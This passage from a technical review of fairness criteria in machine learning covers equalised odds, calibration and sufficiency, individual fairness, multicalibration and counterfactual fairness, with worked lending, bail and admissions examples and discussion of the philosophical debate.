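Hardt and colleagues also provide a method for meeting either condition without retraining. It derives a new prediction using only an existing prediction or score and each person's group. The developer needs outcome data to work out the rule for deriving the new prediction, but not to apply it.

Suppose a bank's classifier approves 80% of repayers and 10% of non-repayers in group a, but 60% of repayers and 20% of non-repayers in group b. On a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis, group a is at (0.1, 0.8) and group b is at (0.2, 0.6). The bank can also ignore the classifier and refuse everyone, which gives (0, 0), or approve everyone, which gives (1, 1). Reversing every decision the classifier makes gives a fourth point for each group. For each group, the bank can reach any point in the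 four-sided figure with these corners by choosing at random between the four policies.

Equalised odds requires both groups to share a point that lies inside both their figures, and the developer picks the one with the lowest expected cost. Group b's figure lies entirely inside group a's, so if the bank wants to lend selectively, the best common point is (0.2, 0.6). Group b's decisions stay as they are. For group a, let p be the chance of approval after a positive prediction and q the chance after a negative one. The bank needs 0.8p + 0.2q = 0.6 for repayers and 0.1p + 0.9q = 0.2 for non-repayers, which gives p = 5/7 and q = 1/7. It must therefore randomly reject two in seven of the group a applicants it would have approved, and randomly approve one in seven of those it would have refused.

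A score gives more freedom than a yes-or-no prediction because the bank can move the threshold. Each threshold produces a true positive rate and a false positive rate, and plotting these pairs for every threshold gives each group's ROC curve. For equal opportunity, the bank picks a true positive rate and finds the threshold at which each group's curve reaches it. One fixed threshold for each of the two groups is enough, without randomizing any decisions.

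Equalised odds is harder because both rates have to match, and two curves may meet only at the corners where the bank approves everyone or no one. The bank can then give the better-predicted group two thresholds, approving everyone above the upper one, refusing everyone below the lower one, and deciding by a weighted coin toss in between. This moves the group to a point below its own curve, where it can match the other group. At each false positive rate, the bank can do no better than the lower curve, so the worst-predicted group limits the rates it can achieve for everyone. Hardt and colleagues prove that if the original score is the best possible estimate of Y from the features and A, no classifier that satisfies equalised odds has a lower expected loss than the one derived this way.

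They tested the method on 301,536 credit scores from the Federal Reserve data, with four racial groups and a lender who breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid default. The lender earned 99.3% of the maximum profit with one threshold for everyone, 92.8% with equal opportunity, 80.2% with equalised odds and 69.8% with demographic parity. With the single threshold, black applicants who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones.

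The bank example shows a troubling effect of equalised odds, which takes loans away from randomly chosen good borrowers in group a without helping anyone in group b. In the credit data, too, equalised odds made it slightly harder for non-defaulters in every group to get a loan. The defence is that losing profit gives the lender a reason to predict better for the worst-predicted group, but this works only if better data exist and cost less than the lost profit. Equal opportunity is easier to defend because it lets the lender use its more accurate predictions where it has them. Both methods use the applicant's group when the decision is made. Title VII would rule this out for employment tests because it bans different cut-offs for different races.

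### How the spread of risk affects error rates

A more basic objection is that unequal error rates may not be a sign of unequal treatment. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) develops this objection at length. Suppose a court knows every defendant's true chance of reoffending, which is either 20% or 60%, and detains everyone whose chance is above 50%. The two groups differ only in how many people are at each level.

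| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| 60% risk, detained | 50 | 20 |
| 20% risk, released | 50 | 80 |
| Would reoffend | 40 | 28 |
| False positive rate | 33% (20 of 60) | 11% (8 of 72) |
| False negative rate | 25% (10 of 40) | 57% (16 of 28) |

The false positive rate is three times as high in group a, a wider gap than ProPublica found. Yet the court treats any two people with the same risk identically, and 60% of the people it detains in each group would reoffend. Unequal treatment would mean using different thresholds for the two groups. The error rates differ because they average over everyone in a group, including the many people far from the threshold. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality, because the averages include people inside the margin as well as those on it.

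Equalising the rates would require the court to treat people with the same risk differently depending on their group. To raise group b's false positive rate to 33%, it would have to detain 20 people in that group with a 20% risk while releasing everyone in group a with that risk. To lower group a's rate to 11%, it would have to release about 33 of the 50 people in that group with a 60% risk while detaining everyone in group b with that risk. The first change harms people who pose little danger, and the second puts future victims at risk, many of whom may belong to group a.

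Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying one threshold to everyone. They allow exceptions. For example, a lender might set different standards to improve the long-run distribution of wealth, and a university might do so because a diverse student body benefits all students. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) supports the emphasis on accuracy by proving that, for well-behaved data and a fixed threshold, a more accurate classifier departs less from the single-threshold ideal, within a margin of error.

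People without a stake in the theory may share this outlook to some degree. Participants in the cancer-detection survey by Tong and colleagues tended to prefer keeping a known difference in accuracy between races, even over a system that gave both races the higher accuracy. This is surprising, since that system was better for one race and no worse for the other. Perhaps the participants doubted that such a system was achievable.

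But the example assumes that the court knows each defendant's true risk. A real court can only estimate it from the rate of reoffending among people with the same recorded features. If the court records less useful information about group a, careful and reckless members of that group will get the same middling score, and many harmless people will score above the threshold. The spread of estimated risk in a group then depends partly on what the court chose to measure. Error rates can reveal this problem, but they can't distinguish it from the case in the table, where the court knows everyone's true risk.

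### The case for equally reliable scores

Northpointe's defence appeals to sufficiency, Y ⊥ A | S, which means that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. Calibration within groups also requires the score to equal the probability of reoffending, P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s for every score and group. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, so they can satisfy sufficiency but not calibration within groups. Predictive parity is sufficiency for a yes-or-no prediction and requires that people with the same prediction reoffend at the same rate whatever their group.

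A score can satisfy sufficiency while the label derived from it violates predictive parity, because, as Hardt and colleagues note, the groups' scores can be distributed differently on each side of the threshold. For example, if everyone above the threshold has a 90% risk in one group and a 60% risk in the other, the scores may be exactly right, but the label "high risk" will mean a different level of risk in each group.

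The case for sufficiency is that a score should indicate the same risk whichever group a person belongs to. In ProPublica's data, 47.5% of women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating. A judge who takes the label at face value will treat those women too harshly, and one who knows about the gap has a reason to discount the label for women. Northpointe sells a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention that Wisconsin and some other jurisdictions use sex-specific tools to avoid this problem.

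A model that learns the true probabilities from all the features, including A, satisfies sufficiency without any instruction to do so. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, state this as a formal proposition, and the reasoning is short. Let the score be S = P(Y = 1 | X, A), the share of positive outcomes among people with the same features and the same group. Now take everyone in group a with a score of 0.3. They may have many different combinations of features, but each combination has a positive rate of 30%, because that is how they came to have the score. Their average is therefore 30%. The same holds for everyone in group b with a score of 0.3. In symbols:

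P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = E[P(Y = 1 | X, A) | S = s, A = a] = s

The argument fails if the model leaves out A and the other features don't supply the same information. Suppose that equal numbers of men and women have a given criminal history, and that 60% of these men and 40% of these women reoffend. A model without sex as a feature gives them all a score of 50%, which is correct on average but too low for the men and too high for the women. Sufficiency can therefore conflict with fairness through unawareness. Sufficiency can also fail in a model that does use A, if the model has too few cases from a group to learn that group's probabilities well.

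Sufficiency tends to come with accurate prediction, so a company that satisfies it has not shown that it did anything for the sake of fairness. Hardt and colleagues regard the condition as a sign that a score makes full predictive use of the protected attribute, rather than as a protection against discrimination. Defenders of sufficiency can accept this description, because they think fairness to individuals requires making the best use of the information.

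### Discriminating with a calibrated score

A lender can satisfy calibration and still discriminate by choosing which information to ignore. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. Suppose 80 of the 100 applicants from group b live in the north of a city and 20 in the south, and the reverse is true of group a. Applicants with steady incomes repay 90% of the time, and the rest repay 10% of the time. In both groups, half of northerners and three quarters of southerners have steady incomes. The average repayment rate is therefore 50% in the north and 70% in the south.

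A bank wants to exclude group b, so it scores applicants only by whether they live in the north or the south, and approves scores above 60%. The scores are perfectly calibrated, because northerners of both groups repay 50% of the time and southerners of both groups 70%. Yet the bank refuses 80 of the 100 applicants from group b, including 40 whose chance of repaying is 90%, and lends to 20 southerners from group a whose chance is 10%. If it also used income, its scores would still be calibrated, and it would approve 55 applicants from group b instead of 20. The same thing can happen without any intent to exclude if a developer never collects income data.

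Comparing error rates distinguishes the two scores, while calibration does not. When the score uses neighbourhood alone, the bank approves 85% of the people in group a who would repay and 26% of those in group b. With income, it approves 95% and 92%. The large gap under the neighbourhood score reflects a real injustice, and the small one that remains with income comes from the spread of risk. This is the best practical argument for reporting error rates, even for someone who rejects equalised odds as a requirement.

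Adding more tests still leaves some differences between groups unchecked. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that if two groups' features are distributed differently, a classifier can pass any finite list of criteria of a broad type and still fail another. Calibration involves infinitely many conditions, one for each way of weighting the scores, but they all concern only the score and the outcome, so they miss differences in the features behind the score. The theorem treats any difference between the groups' data as a potential violation, though many such differences are harmless. It therefore shows that passing a checklist cannot certify fairness, not that every classifier is unfair.

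Hardt and colleagues use two imaginary cases to make a related point about their own measure. In one, a lender improves its predictions by using the language an applicant speaks at home, which affects the score only because it reveals the applicant's group. In the other, the lender uses wealth, which directly affects repayment and happens to differ between groups. Most people would call the first case profiling and be less troubled by the second. They choose the numbers so that outcomes, groups and scores have exactly the same joint distribution in both cases. Each lender's best score satisfies sufficiency and violates equalised odds, so neither measure distinguishes the cases.

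### The philosophers' dispute

Philosophers have asked whether fairness requires either measure. Long (2020) objects in *Fairness in machine learning* that talk of a trade-off between calibration and equal false positive rates assumes that both matter. The paper argues that equal false positive rates are not a measure of fairness.

Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) extends the criticism to almost every statistical criterion. Hedden imagines people sorted into two rooms. Each person holds a coin marked with its chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses that chance as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above one half. Nobody seems to have a complaint against this algorithm, since it uses all the relevant information and ignores the rooms.

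Suppose the first room has ten coins with a 90% chance of heads and ten with a 10% chance, and the second has ten with 60% and ten with 40%. The base rates are equal, since on average ten coins land heads in each room. But the expected false positive rate is 10% in the first room and 40% in the second, and the expected positive predictive values are 90% and 60%. Moving a few of the 90% coins to the second room would break demographic parity too. If the algorithm is fair, none of these criteria can be necessary for fairness. The algorithm still satisfies calibration within groups, because coins with the same score have the same chance of heads in both rooms. The example therefore gives no reason to reject calibration as a requirement for fairness, though it does not prove that fairness requires it.

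Deborah Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) defends a role for error rates. She argues that equal predictive accuracy concerns what to believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns how to act. The ratio of false positives to false negatives bears on action because it reflects how a system balances the harms of the two kinds of error. In ProPublica's data there were about 1.5 false positives for every false negative among black defendants, and about 0.8 among white defendants. Hellman treats such a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, but does not claim that it is unfair in itself. This is compatible with the coin example, where the suspicion arises and investigation dispels it.

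Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues criticize the coin example in *People Are Not Coins* (2022). A coin's chance of heads is a fact about that coin, whereas a defendant's risk score comes from data about other people who resemble the defendant in some recorded characteristics. They argue that this difference matters morally, so a criterion that is unnecessary for coins may still be necessary for predictions about people.

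The redlining example gives this reply some support. An applicant from the north with a steady income scores 50% or 90% depending on what the bank records, whereas the chance marked on a coin doesn't depend on what anyone records. Hedden's defenders can answer that the bank's wrong is ignoring income, and that the unequal error rates are only a symptom of it. That seems right about what makes the bank's conduct unfair, but an auditor who cannot see which information a lender left out may have little evidence besides the error rates.

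## Similar treatment for similar individuals and for overlapping subgroups

Demographic parity, equalised odds and sufficiency all compare averages over groups, which can hide arbitrary treatment of individuals. Suppose a bank approves only applicants with even application numbers. In every group, it will approve about half of those who would repay and half of those who would not. The bank satisfies demographic parity and equalised odds, but two otherwise identical applicants can get opposite decisions.

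The arbitrariness can also be deliberate. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes an advertiser who shows an advert equally often to a protected group and to everyone else, but chooses people in the group who are likely to want the product and people outside it who are not. As a result, almost everyone who clicks belongs to the group.

### A distance between people

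Dwork and colleagues proposed a condition on pairs of people instead. It starts from a distance d(x, y) between any two people x and y, which runs from 0 for people who are alike for the task at hand to 1 for people who are completely different. The classifier may use chance, so each person has a probability of approval. Individual fairness requires, for every pair,

|P(Ŷ = 1 for x) − P(Ŷ = 1 for y)| ≤ d(x, y)

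Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. It can always be met by giving everyone the same chance of approval. The task is then to find the classifier with the lowest expected loss for the decision maker among those that meet the condition. The loss and the constraints are linear in the probabilities, so this is a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

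Suppose three people apply for a loan. Ana has a 90% chance of repaying, Ben 80% and Cleo 30%. A regulator defines the distance between two applicants as the difference between these chances, which gives 0.1 for Ana and Ben, 0.5 for Ben and Cleo, and 0.6 for Ana and Cleo. A repaid loan earns the bank $1,000 and a default costs it $5,000. The bank therefore expects to earn $400 from Ana, lose $200 on Ben and lose $3,200 on Cleo, so without the fairness condition it would approve only Ana.

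Let a, b and c be the chances of approval for Ana, Ben and Cleo. The linear programme maximises 400a − 200b − 3,200c, where each chance lies between 0 and 1 and no two applicants' chances differ by more than the distance between them. Each extra percentage point for Ana earns the bank $4. Once she is ten points ahead of Ben, the bank must also give him a point each time, which costs $2 and leaves a net gain of $2. Once Ana reaches 60%, any further increase also requires raising Cleo's chance, at $32 a point. The best fair classifier therefore approves Ana with probability 0.6 and Ben with probability 0.5, and never approves Cleo. The bank's expected profit falls from $400 to $140.

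A sharp threshold fails this condition because it always approves Ana and always refuses Ben. The single threshold that Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend can therefore violate individual fairness, even though it treats people with equal risk identically. The regulator can loosen the condition by multiplying every distance by a constant, as in the general definition in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026). With a constant of ten, the bank may approve Ana and refuse Ben. The regulator therefore has to decide which differences between applicants are relevant and how much each should count.

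### Who sets the distance

Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator could impose the distance or a civil rights organisation could propose it. They say it should be public. Loftus and colleagues object that this replaces the problem of defining fairness with that of defining a fair distance. Many features vary with race or sex, so a distance built from them can reintroduce discrimination. If Ben's 80% reflects stricter record-keeping for his group, the distance of 0.1 between him and Ana is already unfair.

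Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying the distance is one of the most challenging parts of their proposal. They argue that lenders and colleges already rely on such distances, in the form of credit scores and combinations of grades and test results, and that publishing them would open them to debate. Publishing the formula would be a real improvement on keeping it secret, but the regulator would still need a way to choose one.

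The simplest rule counts two people as similar if they differ only in protected features. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, show how this can miss discrimination. Suppose that the law allows only women to take a three-month parental leave, and that an employer refuses a bonus to every woman. A woman who took the leave has no male counterpart with the same record, so no comparison exposes the refusal. (Counterfactual fairness compares her with a version of herself in which everything her sex causes has changed as well.)

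Researchers have also tried to learn the distance, and *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) describes several attempts. Zemel and colleagues (2013) grouped people into clusters around typical cases, so that a computer can place new applicants without a hand-written distance. Lahoti and colleagues (2019) also used clustering, and noted that their method indirectly improved group fairness because it removed information about protected attributes. Jung and colleagues (2019) used the judgements of a panel of people who compared pairs of candidates.

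With these methods, the regulator does not have to specify a distance for every pair. But a panel can judge only a sample of pairs, and *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) points out that no method based on samples can guarantee individual fairness for everyone. If the panel's judgements depend on a sensitive feature missing from the data, the distance can appear arbitrarily complex given the features available to the learning algorithm. The paper therefore offers a weaker guarantee. A learned distance also reflects the panel's opinions, and the surveys of lay people described earlier give little reason to expect different panels to agree. Binns concludes that individual fairness remains particularly difficult to implement because decision makers have no clear process for choosing a distance.

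### When individual fairness produces equal rates

Individual fairness leads to demographic parity when the groups are close together under the chosen distance. Dwork and colleagues measure this closeness with the earthmover distance, the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move for the two groups to be distributed alike. They prove that, if no two people are more than 1 apart, the earthmover distance equals the largest gap in selection rates that an individually fair classifier can produce.

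For example, suppose half of group a resembles Ana and half resembles Cleo, while a quarter of group b resembles Ana and three quarters resemble Cleo. To match the groups, a quarter of group b has to move a distance of 0.6, so the earthmover distance is 0.15. An individually fair bank's approval rates for the two groups can then differ by at most 15 percentage points. If the groups had the same mix of applicants, the rates would have to be equal.

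The two requirements conflict when the groups are far apart. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority that makes up 10% of the population, where 90% of the minority and 10% of the majority have low credit scores. A lender has two adverts, one with better terms. If it must treat people with similar scores alike and show the better advert to both groups at the same rate, it can only do so by giving everyone the same chance of seeing it.

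Without a parity requirement, a hostile lender could show everyone with a low score an advert designed to drive them away. The lender would lose 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority, yet still satisfy individual fairness, which allows people with very different scores to be treated differently.

Dwork and colleagues propose a compromise, "fair affirmative action", which requires parity between groups and similar treatment of similar people within each group, but relaxes the similarity requirement across groups. An optimisation programme first matches each minority member to a mixture of majority members, keeping the distances as small as possible while spreading the minority evenly over the whole majority. Each minority member then receives the average treatment of those matches. The lender can't deliberately fill its quota with unsuitable people, because the matching determines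 who gets which treatment.

Binns argues that the conflict between individual and group fairness is only apparent. In his example, a college believes that disadvantage lowers one group's scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, by an average of 100 points. It can then treat a score of 1500 in that group as similar to 1600 in the other. This adjustment reflects the same belief as demographic parity, that unjust structures caused the gap. A college that attributes the gap to personal choices can use unadjusted scores, or a group measure such as equal calibration. The conflict appears when someone combines unadjusted scores with demographic parity, because the two reflect different views of what caused the gap.

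Binns also denies that individual fairness treats people as individuals in any deep sense. Two applicants with the same recorded features get the same prediction even if their circumstances differ, so each combination of features in effect defines a small group.

This argument is convincing about principles, but the measures still differ in practice. A college that thinks disadvantage explains only half of the gap can adjust the distance to reflect that view, which exact parity doesn't allow. But a flat adjustment gives the same number of points to an applicant who had private tutors as to one who had none.

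### Combinations of groups

Between the whole group and the single person lie many overlapping subgroups. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, show why checking race and sex separately is not enough. In their example the population contains equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women, and a classifier approves people as follows:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
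|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier can satisfy demographic parity by race and by sex yet approve no black women. If the true outcomes are unrelated to race and sex, the same classifier also satisfies equalised odds for each attribute, but not for combinations of race and sex. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, and it can happen unintentionally.

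Kearns and colleagues ask for equal rates in every subgroup that a simple rule can define from the protected attributes. Requiring equal rates in every possible subgroup would rule out any imperfect classifier, since the people it gets wrong are themselves a subgroup. They weight each gap in rates by the subgroup's size, so a large gap counts for less if it affects few people.

Even simple rules produce many subgroups. For example, 18 yes-or-no attributes give more than 260,000 combinations of values. A moderately large data set is enough to estimate the rates accurately, but finding the worst subgroup is hard. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to agnostic learning, which means finding the best-fitting rule in a class even if none fits perfectly. No known method solves this problem efficiently in all cases, though ordinary learning algorithms often do well in practice.

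In Kearns and colleagues' method, one algorithm trains a classifier and another searches for the subgroup with the worst fairness violation. The first then retrains with a penalty for that violation, and the process repeats. They tested the method on 1,994 US communities, predicting which ones had high rates of violent crime. They defined subgroups using 18 features, mostly about race, and compared false positive rates. Always predicting low crime would give an error rate of about 30%, while their classifiers ranged from 21% error with no measured unfairness to 12% error with unfairness of 0.025.

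That last figure is a gap in false positive rates multiplied by a share of the population, so it can be small even when the gap is large. It could mean a 25-point gap for a subgroup whose low-crime members make up a tenth of all communities. The experiment also measured fairness on the training data, so it tests whether the method works computationally rather than how well the results carry over to new cases.

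### Repairing a score round by round

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) applies a similar idea to calibration. A score is multicalibrated for a list of groups if it is calibrated, within a small tolerance, in every group. The groups can overlap and need not involve protected attributes.

Multicalibration would require the redlining bank, which scored applicants only by neighbourhood, to raise the scores of northerners with steady incomes if they are one of the listed subgroups.

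The correction starts by giving everyone a score of one half. It then checks each listed group at each score. Where the average outcome differs from the score by more than the tolerance, it shifts those people's scores by the difference, and it repeats the checks until nothing needs to change. Suppose a bank lists three groups, women, men and northerners, and that the four sets of borrowers below are the same size:

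| | Repay | Start | Women and men checked | Northerners checked | Women and men checked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern women | 30% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Southern women | 50% | 50% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Northern men | 50% | 50% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Southern men | 70% | 50% | 60% | 60% | 70% |

Women and men need a second check because, after the northerners' scores were corrected, only southern women still had a score of 40% and only southern men still had a score of 60%, and both scores were too low. The average squared difference between the scores and the true rates falls from 0.02 to 0.01, then to 0.005, and finally to zero. In general, every correction reduces this error by at least a fixed amount, so the process must end.

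For the same reason, multicalibration reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a bank can convert any existing score into a multicalibrated one whose squared error is at most slightly higher, a guarantee that equalised odds lacks. Corrections that change the scores a lot make them more accurate.

The protection covers only the groups on the list. Suppose black men and white women always repay, and black women and white men never do. A score of 50% for everyone is calibrated for each race and each sex, so the process stops immediately unless the list includes the combinations. A longer list needs only modestly more data but takes longer to check. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that the general problem is again as hard as agnostic learning.

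Multicalibration also takes the recorded outcomes as given. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that it does not address unfair data and helps little if the records contain too few features to tell qualified members of a group from the rest. It suits cases where a difference between groups is real and worth predicting. Tay-Sachs disease, for example, is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A genetic testing company should predict it accurately within both populations, even if that means more false positives in one.

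### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Companies were slow to adopt multicalibration. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) argue in *MCGrad* that this was because companies had to define every group by hand, and because existing algorithms were slow and could make predictions worse. Their method, developed at Meta, needs only a list of features. It trains decision trees on those features and the current score to find regions where the score is wrong, and repeats this until the error on held-out data stops falling.

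Meta uses the method in hundreds of models. In live tests, it beat Platt scaling, a standard correction that applies one curve to everyone's scores, on 24 of 27 models. On another internal platform with more than 120 models, it reduced calibration error in 86% of them. These results are strong evidence that multicalibration is practical on a large scale and can improve predictions. They are weaker evidence about fairness, since overall accuracy can rise even if decisions for a small protected group don't improve.

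Other researchers are extending multicalibration to imperfect data. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) tests whether weak labels, which carry only partial information about the true outcomes, can be used to measure and correct a score without a separate set of clean labels. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) describes using multicalibration when a model is applied to a population unlike the one in its training data, but notes that the exact scope of the guarantees there still needs a more general treatment.

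Popoola and Sheppard argue that equal treatment should also cover the reasons for a decision. They imagine two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. Both are approved, but in the model's explanation, debt counts more heavily against one of them. Comparing only the decisions would not reveal this difference. Their survey includes a measure that detects such differences across combinations of groups.

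According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), halving the average calibration error takes about four times as much data for ordinary calibration and, unless the list of groups is short, about eight times as much for multicalibration. The best known methods for predictions made one at a time, which *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) reviews, also need about eight times as much data to halve the error. This is a serious obstacle for small subgroups, which usually have the fewest records.

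## Counterfactual fairness

A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would be the same for a person and for a hypothetical version of that person who differs only in the protected attribute and whatever that attribute causes. Individual fairness instead requires similar treatment for similar people, which depends on a separate definition of similarity.

### The moral case

Loftus and colleagues connect their intuition about factors outside a person's control to luck egalitarianism, a family of theories in political philosophy that consider inequalities unjust if they result from bad luck but potentially acceptable if they result from people's own choices. A lender should therefore reduce or remove the direct and indirect influence of such factors on its decisions. For example, if a prejudiced employer rejects a job applicant because of her group and a bank then refuses her a loan because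 she has no job, her group has indirectly affected the bank's decision.

The review cites two experiments as evidence that ordinary people share this intuition. In *Just Luck*, Cappelen, Konow and colleagues (2013) studied views about gains and losses from taking risks. Many participants cared only about whether people had equal opportunities beforehand, but most favoured some redistribution afterwards. Many also distinguished between inequalities due to luck and those due to choices. In *Luck, choice and responsibility* (Mollerstrom, Reme and Sørensen, 2015), spectators could redistribute resources between two people exposed to both controllable and uncontrollable luck. Some spectators removed every inequality or none. Many others compensated uncontrollable bad luck only in some cases, depending on the person's choice about the controllable risk, even though the two kinds of luck were independent.

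The second result fits the principle badly, since a consistent luck egalitarian would compensate people for bad luck they couldn't control, regardless of their other choices. Neither experiment was about race or sex. Together they show that many people care about control, which supports the principle somewhat but this measure only a little.

The principle is also broader than the measure. Talent and parents' wealth are outside a person's control too, but counterfactual fairness removes only the influence of attributes that someone has listed as protected. Kusner and colleagues would normally also protect the causes of a protected attribute. Otherwise a lender that protects an applicant's race could still use her mother's race.

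### The definition

A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every combination of features x and protected attribute a,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ that A could take. X stands for the person's other recorded features, and U for the background variables of the causal model. The subscript A←a′ means that an intervention sets A to a′ and that everything A causes changes accordingly. The left side therefore describes the prediction in the actual world, and the right side describes it in the counterfactual world. The facts after the vertical bar are the same on both sides because both concern the same real person. The definition uses probabilities because those facts may not reveal U exactly.

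A weaker condition would require only that interventions on A leave the average prediction unchanged. In an example from Loftus and colleagues that meets this condition, half the population would get a loan only as members of group a, and the other half only as members of group b. Moving everyone into either group gives a 50% approval rate, yet each person's decision depends entirely on their group. Counterfactual fairness rules this out, but it relies on claims about individuals that no experiment can check directly, because nobody can observe the same person under both group memberships.

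### A worked example

Suppose a college uses an admissions test with scores X = 60 + 10A + U. Members of the advantaged group have A = 1 and score ten points higher because they went to better schools. U is the part of the score that does not depend on the group, and it averages zero in both groups.

One applicant has A = 0 and a score of 65. To find her counterfactual score, the college infers her background variable, U = 65 − 60 = 5, then changes A to 1 and recomputes the score as 60 + 10 + 5 = 75. If the college admits everyone who scores at least 70, it refuses her but would have admitted her if A had been 1, so the rule is unfair to her. A second applicant has A = 1, a score of 75 and the same background variable, U = 5. With A = 0, he would have scored 65.

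A rule that depends only on U, such as admitting everyone with U of at least 3, treats these two applicants alike because changing A does not change U. The college needs to know A to calculate U = X − 60 − 10A, however, so it can't meet this standard by deleting the protected attribute.

An auditor could easily mistake this fair rule for a discriminatory one by changing an applicant's group without changing her score. An applicant with A = 0 and a score of 70 has U = 10. If the auditor changes only the group on her form, the college will calculate U = 0 and reject her. But someone with A = 1 and a score of 70 is a different person with a lower U. Had this applicant belonged to the other group, she would have scored 80, and her U would still be 10. Kusner and colleagues stress the difference between comparing two people with the same features and comparing one person across two worlds.

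The protected attribute can also affect the outcome the college wants to predict. Suppose first-year grades are Y = 50 + 4A + U, and the four-point difference between groups comes from discrimination at the college. A regression of Y on X and A will recover this equation and predict 55 for the first applicant and 59 for the second. Both predictions are perfectly accurate but counterfactually unfair. If the two groups are the same size, the best predictor that uses only U is 52 + U, which predicts 57 for both applicants and is wrong by two points for everyone.

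Supporters of equalised odds see it as an advantage that a perfect classifier always satisfies their measure. Kusner and colleagues disagree. They argue that when the protected attribute A is a cause of the outcome Y, Y itself carries the unfairness, so a fair predictor should not reproduce Y fully.

### Three levels of assumptions

Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only non-descendants of A, meaning variables that A does not cause directly or indirectly. Intervening on A does not change these variables, so it does not change anything calculated from them. A descendant such as the test score can be used only in a combination that cancels out the effect of A, such as X − 10A. The researchers describe three levels for building such a predictor, with stronger assumptions at each level.

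At Level 1, the predictor uses only recorded features that are non-descendants of A. The analyst has to know which features A affects, but not how. In many problems few or no features qualify, because race and sex can affect education, income, address and much else.

Level 2 adds latent variables, which are unmeasured factors that the analyst believes influence the recorded features. A student's knowledge, for instance, affects both school grades and test scores. Because the features do not determine a latent variable exactly, the training algorithm draws several plausible values for each person, makes a copy of the person's record for each value, and fits the predictor to the enlarged data set. For a new applicant, the analyst averages the predictions over the plausible values.

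At Level 3, the analyst assumes that each feature is a function of its recorded causes plus an error term, as in the test-score example. Subtraction then gives each person's exact error terms, which the predictor uses as inputs. This extracts the most information from the features but requires the strongest assumption, that belonging to a group shifts everyone's score by the same amount.

### The law-school experiment

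Kusner and colleagues demonstrated the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The task was to predict a student's first-year average grade from race, sex, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and Law School Admission Test (LSAT) score. The researchers believed that race and sex affect both GPA and LSAT scores, which left no usable features at Level 1.

For Level 2, they assumed that a latent variable called knowledge, K, unrelated to race and sex, affects GPA, LSAT score and first-year grade. They estimated K for each student and used it as the only input to a predictor called Fair K. For Level 3, they fitted separate models to predict GPA and LSAT score from race and sex. The residuals, or how much better or worse each student did than predicted, became the inputs to a predictor called Fair Add. They trained all the predictors on 80% of the students and tested them on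 the rest. The table gives the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical size of a mistake.

| Predictor | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | Residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Fair K | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

Fair Add's error was about 5% higher than the full model's, and Fair K's was about 6% higher. Part of this increase is intended, because the researchers regarded the first-year grades themselves as biased by race and sex.

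They also checked how far the two ordinary predictors departed from counterfactual fairness. Assuming the Level 2 model was true, they generated artificial students with their original race and sex and again with a different race or sex, then compared the predicted grades. The full model's predictions shifted when race changed, and the unaware model's shifted less. Changing sex made little difference to either model's predictions because the estimated effects of sex on GPA and LSAT scores were very small.

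The experiment shows that the loss of accuracy can be modest. It can't show that Fair K is fair to real law students, because the researchers judged fairness using a causal model they had assumed. They answer that researchers usually assess causal methods this way, and that validating the causal model is a separate task with its own literature. That is a reasonable defence of a first demonstration, but a law school would still need to know whether K represents knowledge. In practice, K is whatever makes grades and test scores rise together among students of the same race and sex, which could include family money or expensive coaching.

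In one demonstration of counterfactual fairness, Kusner and colleagues modelled 38,609 police stops of men in New York in 2014. Officers arrested 12.1% of the white men they stopped and 19.8% of the Black Hispanic men. The researchers assumed a latent variable called "criminality", independent of race, and estimated who would have been arrested if everyone had been white. They wrote that they offered the model only as an illustration and did not claim it had a solid theoretical basis.

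### Methods from 2025 and 2026

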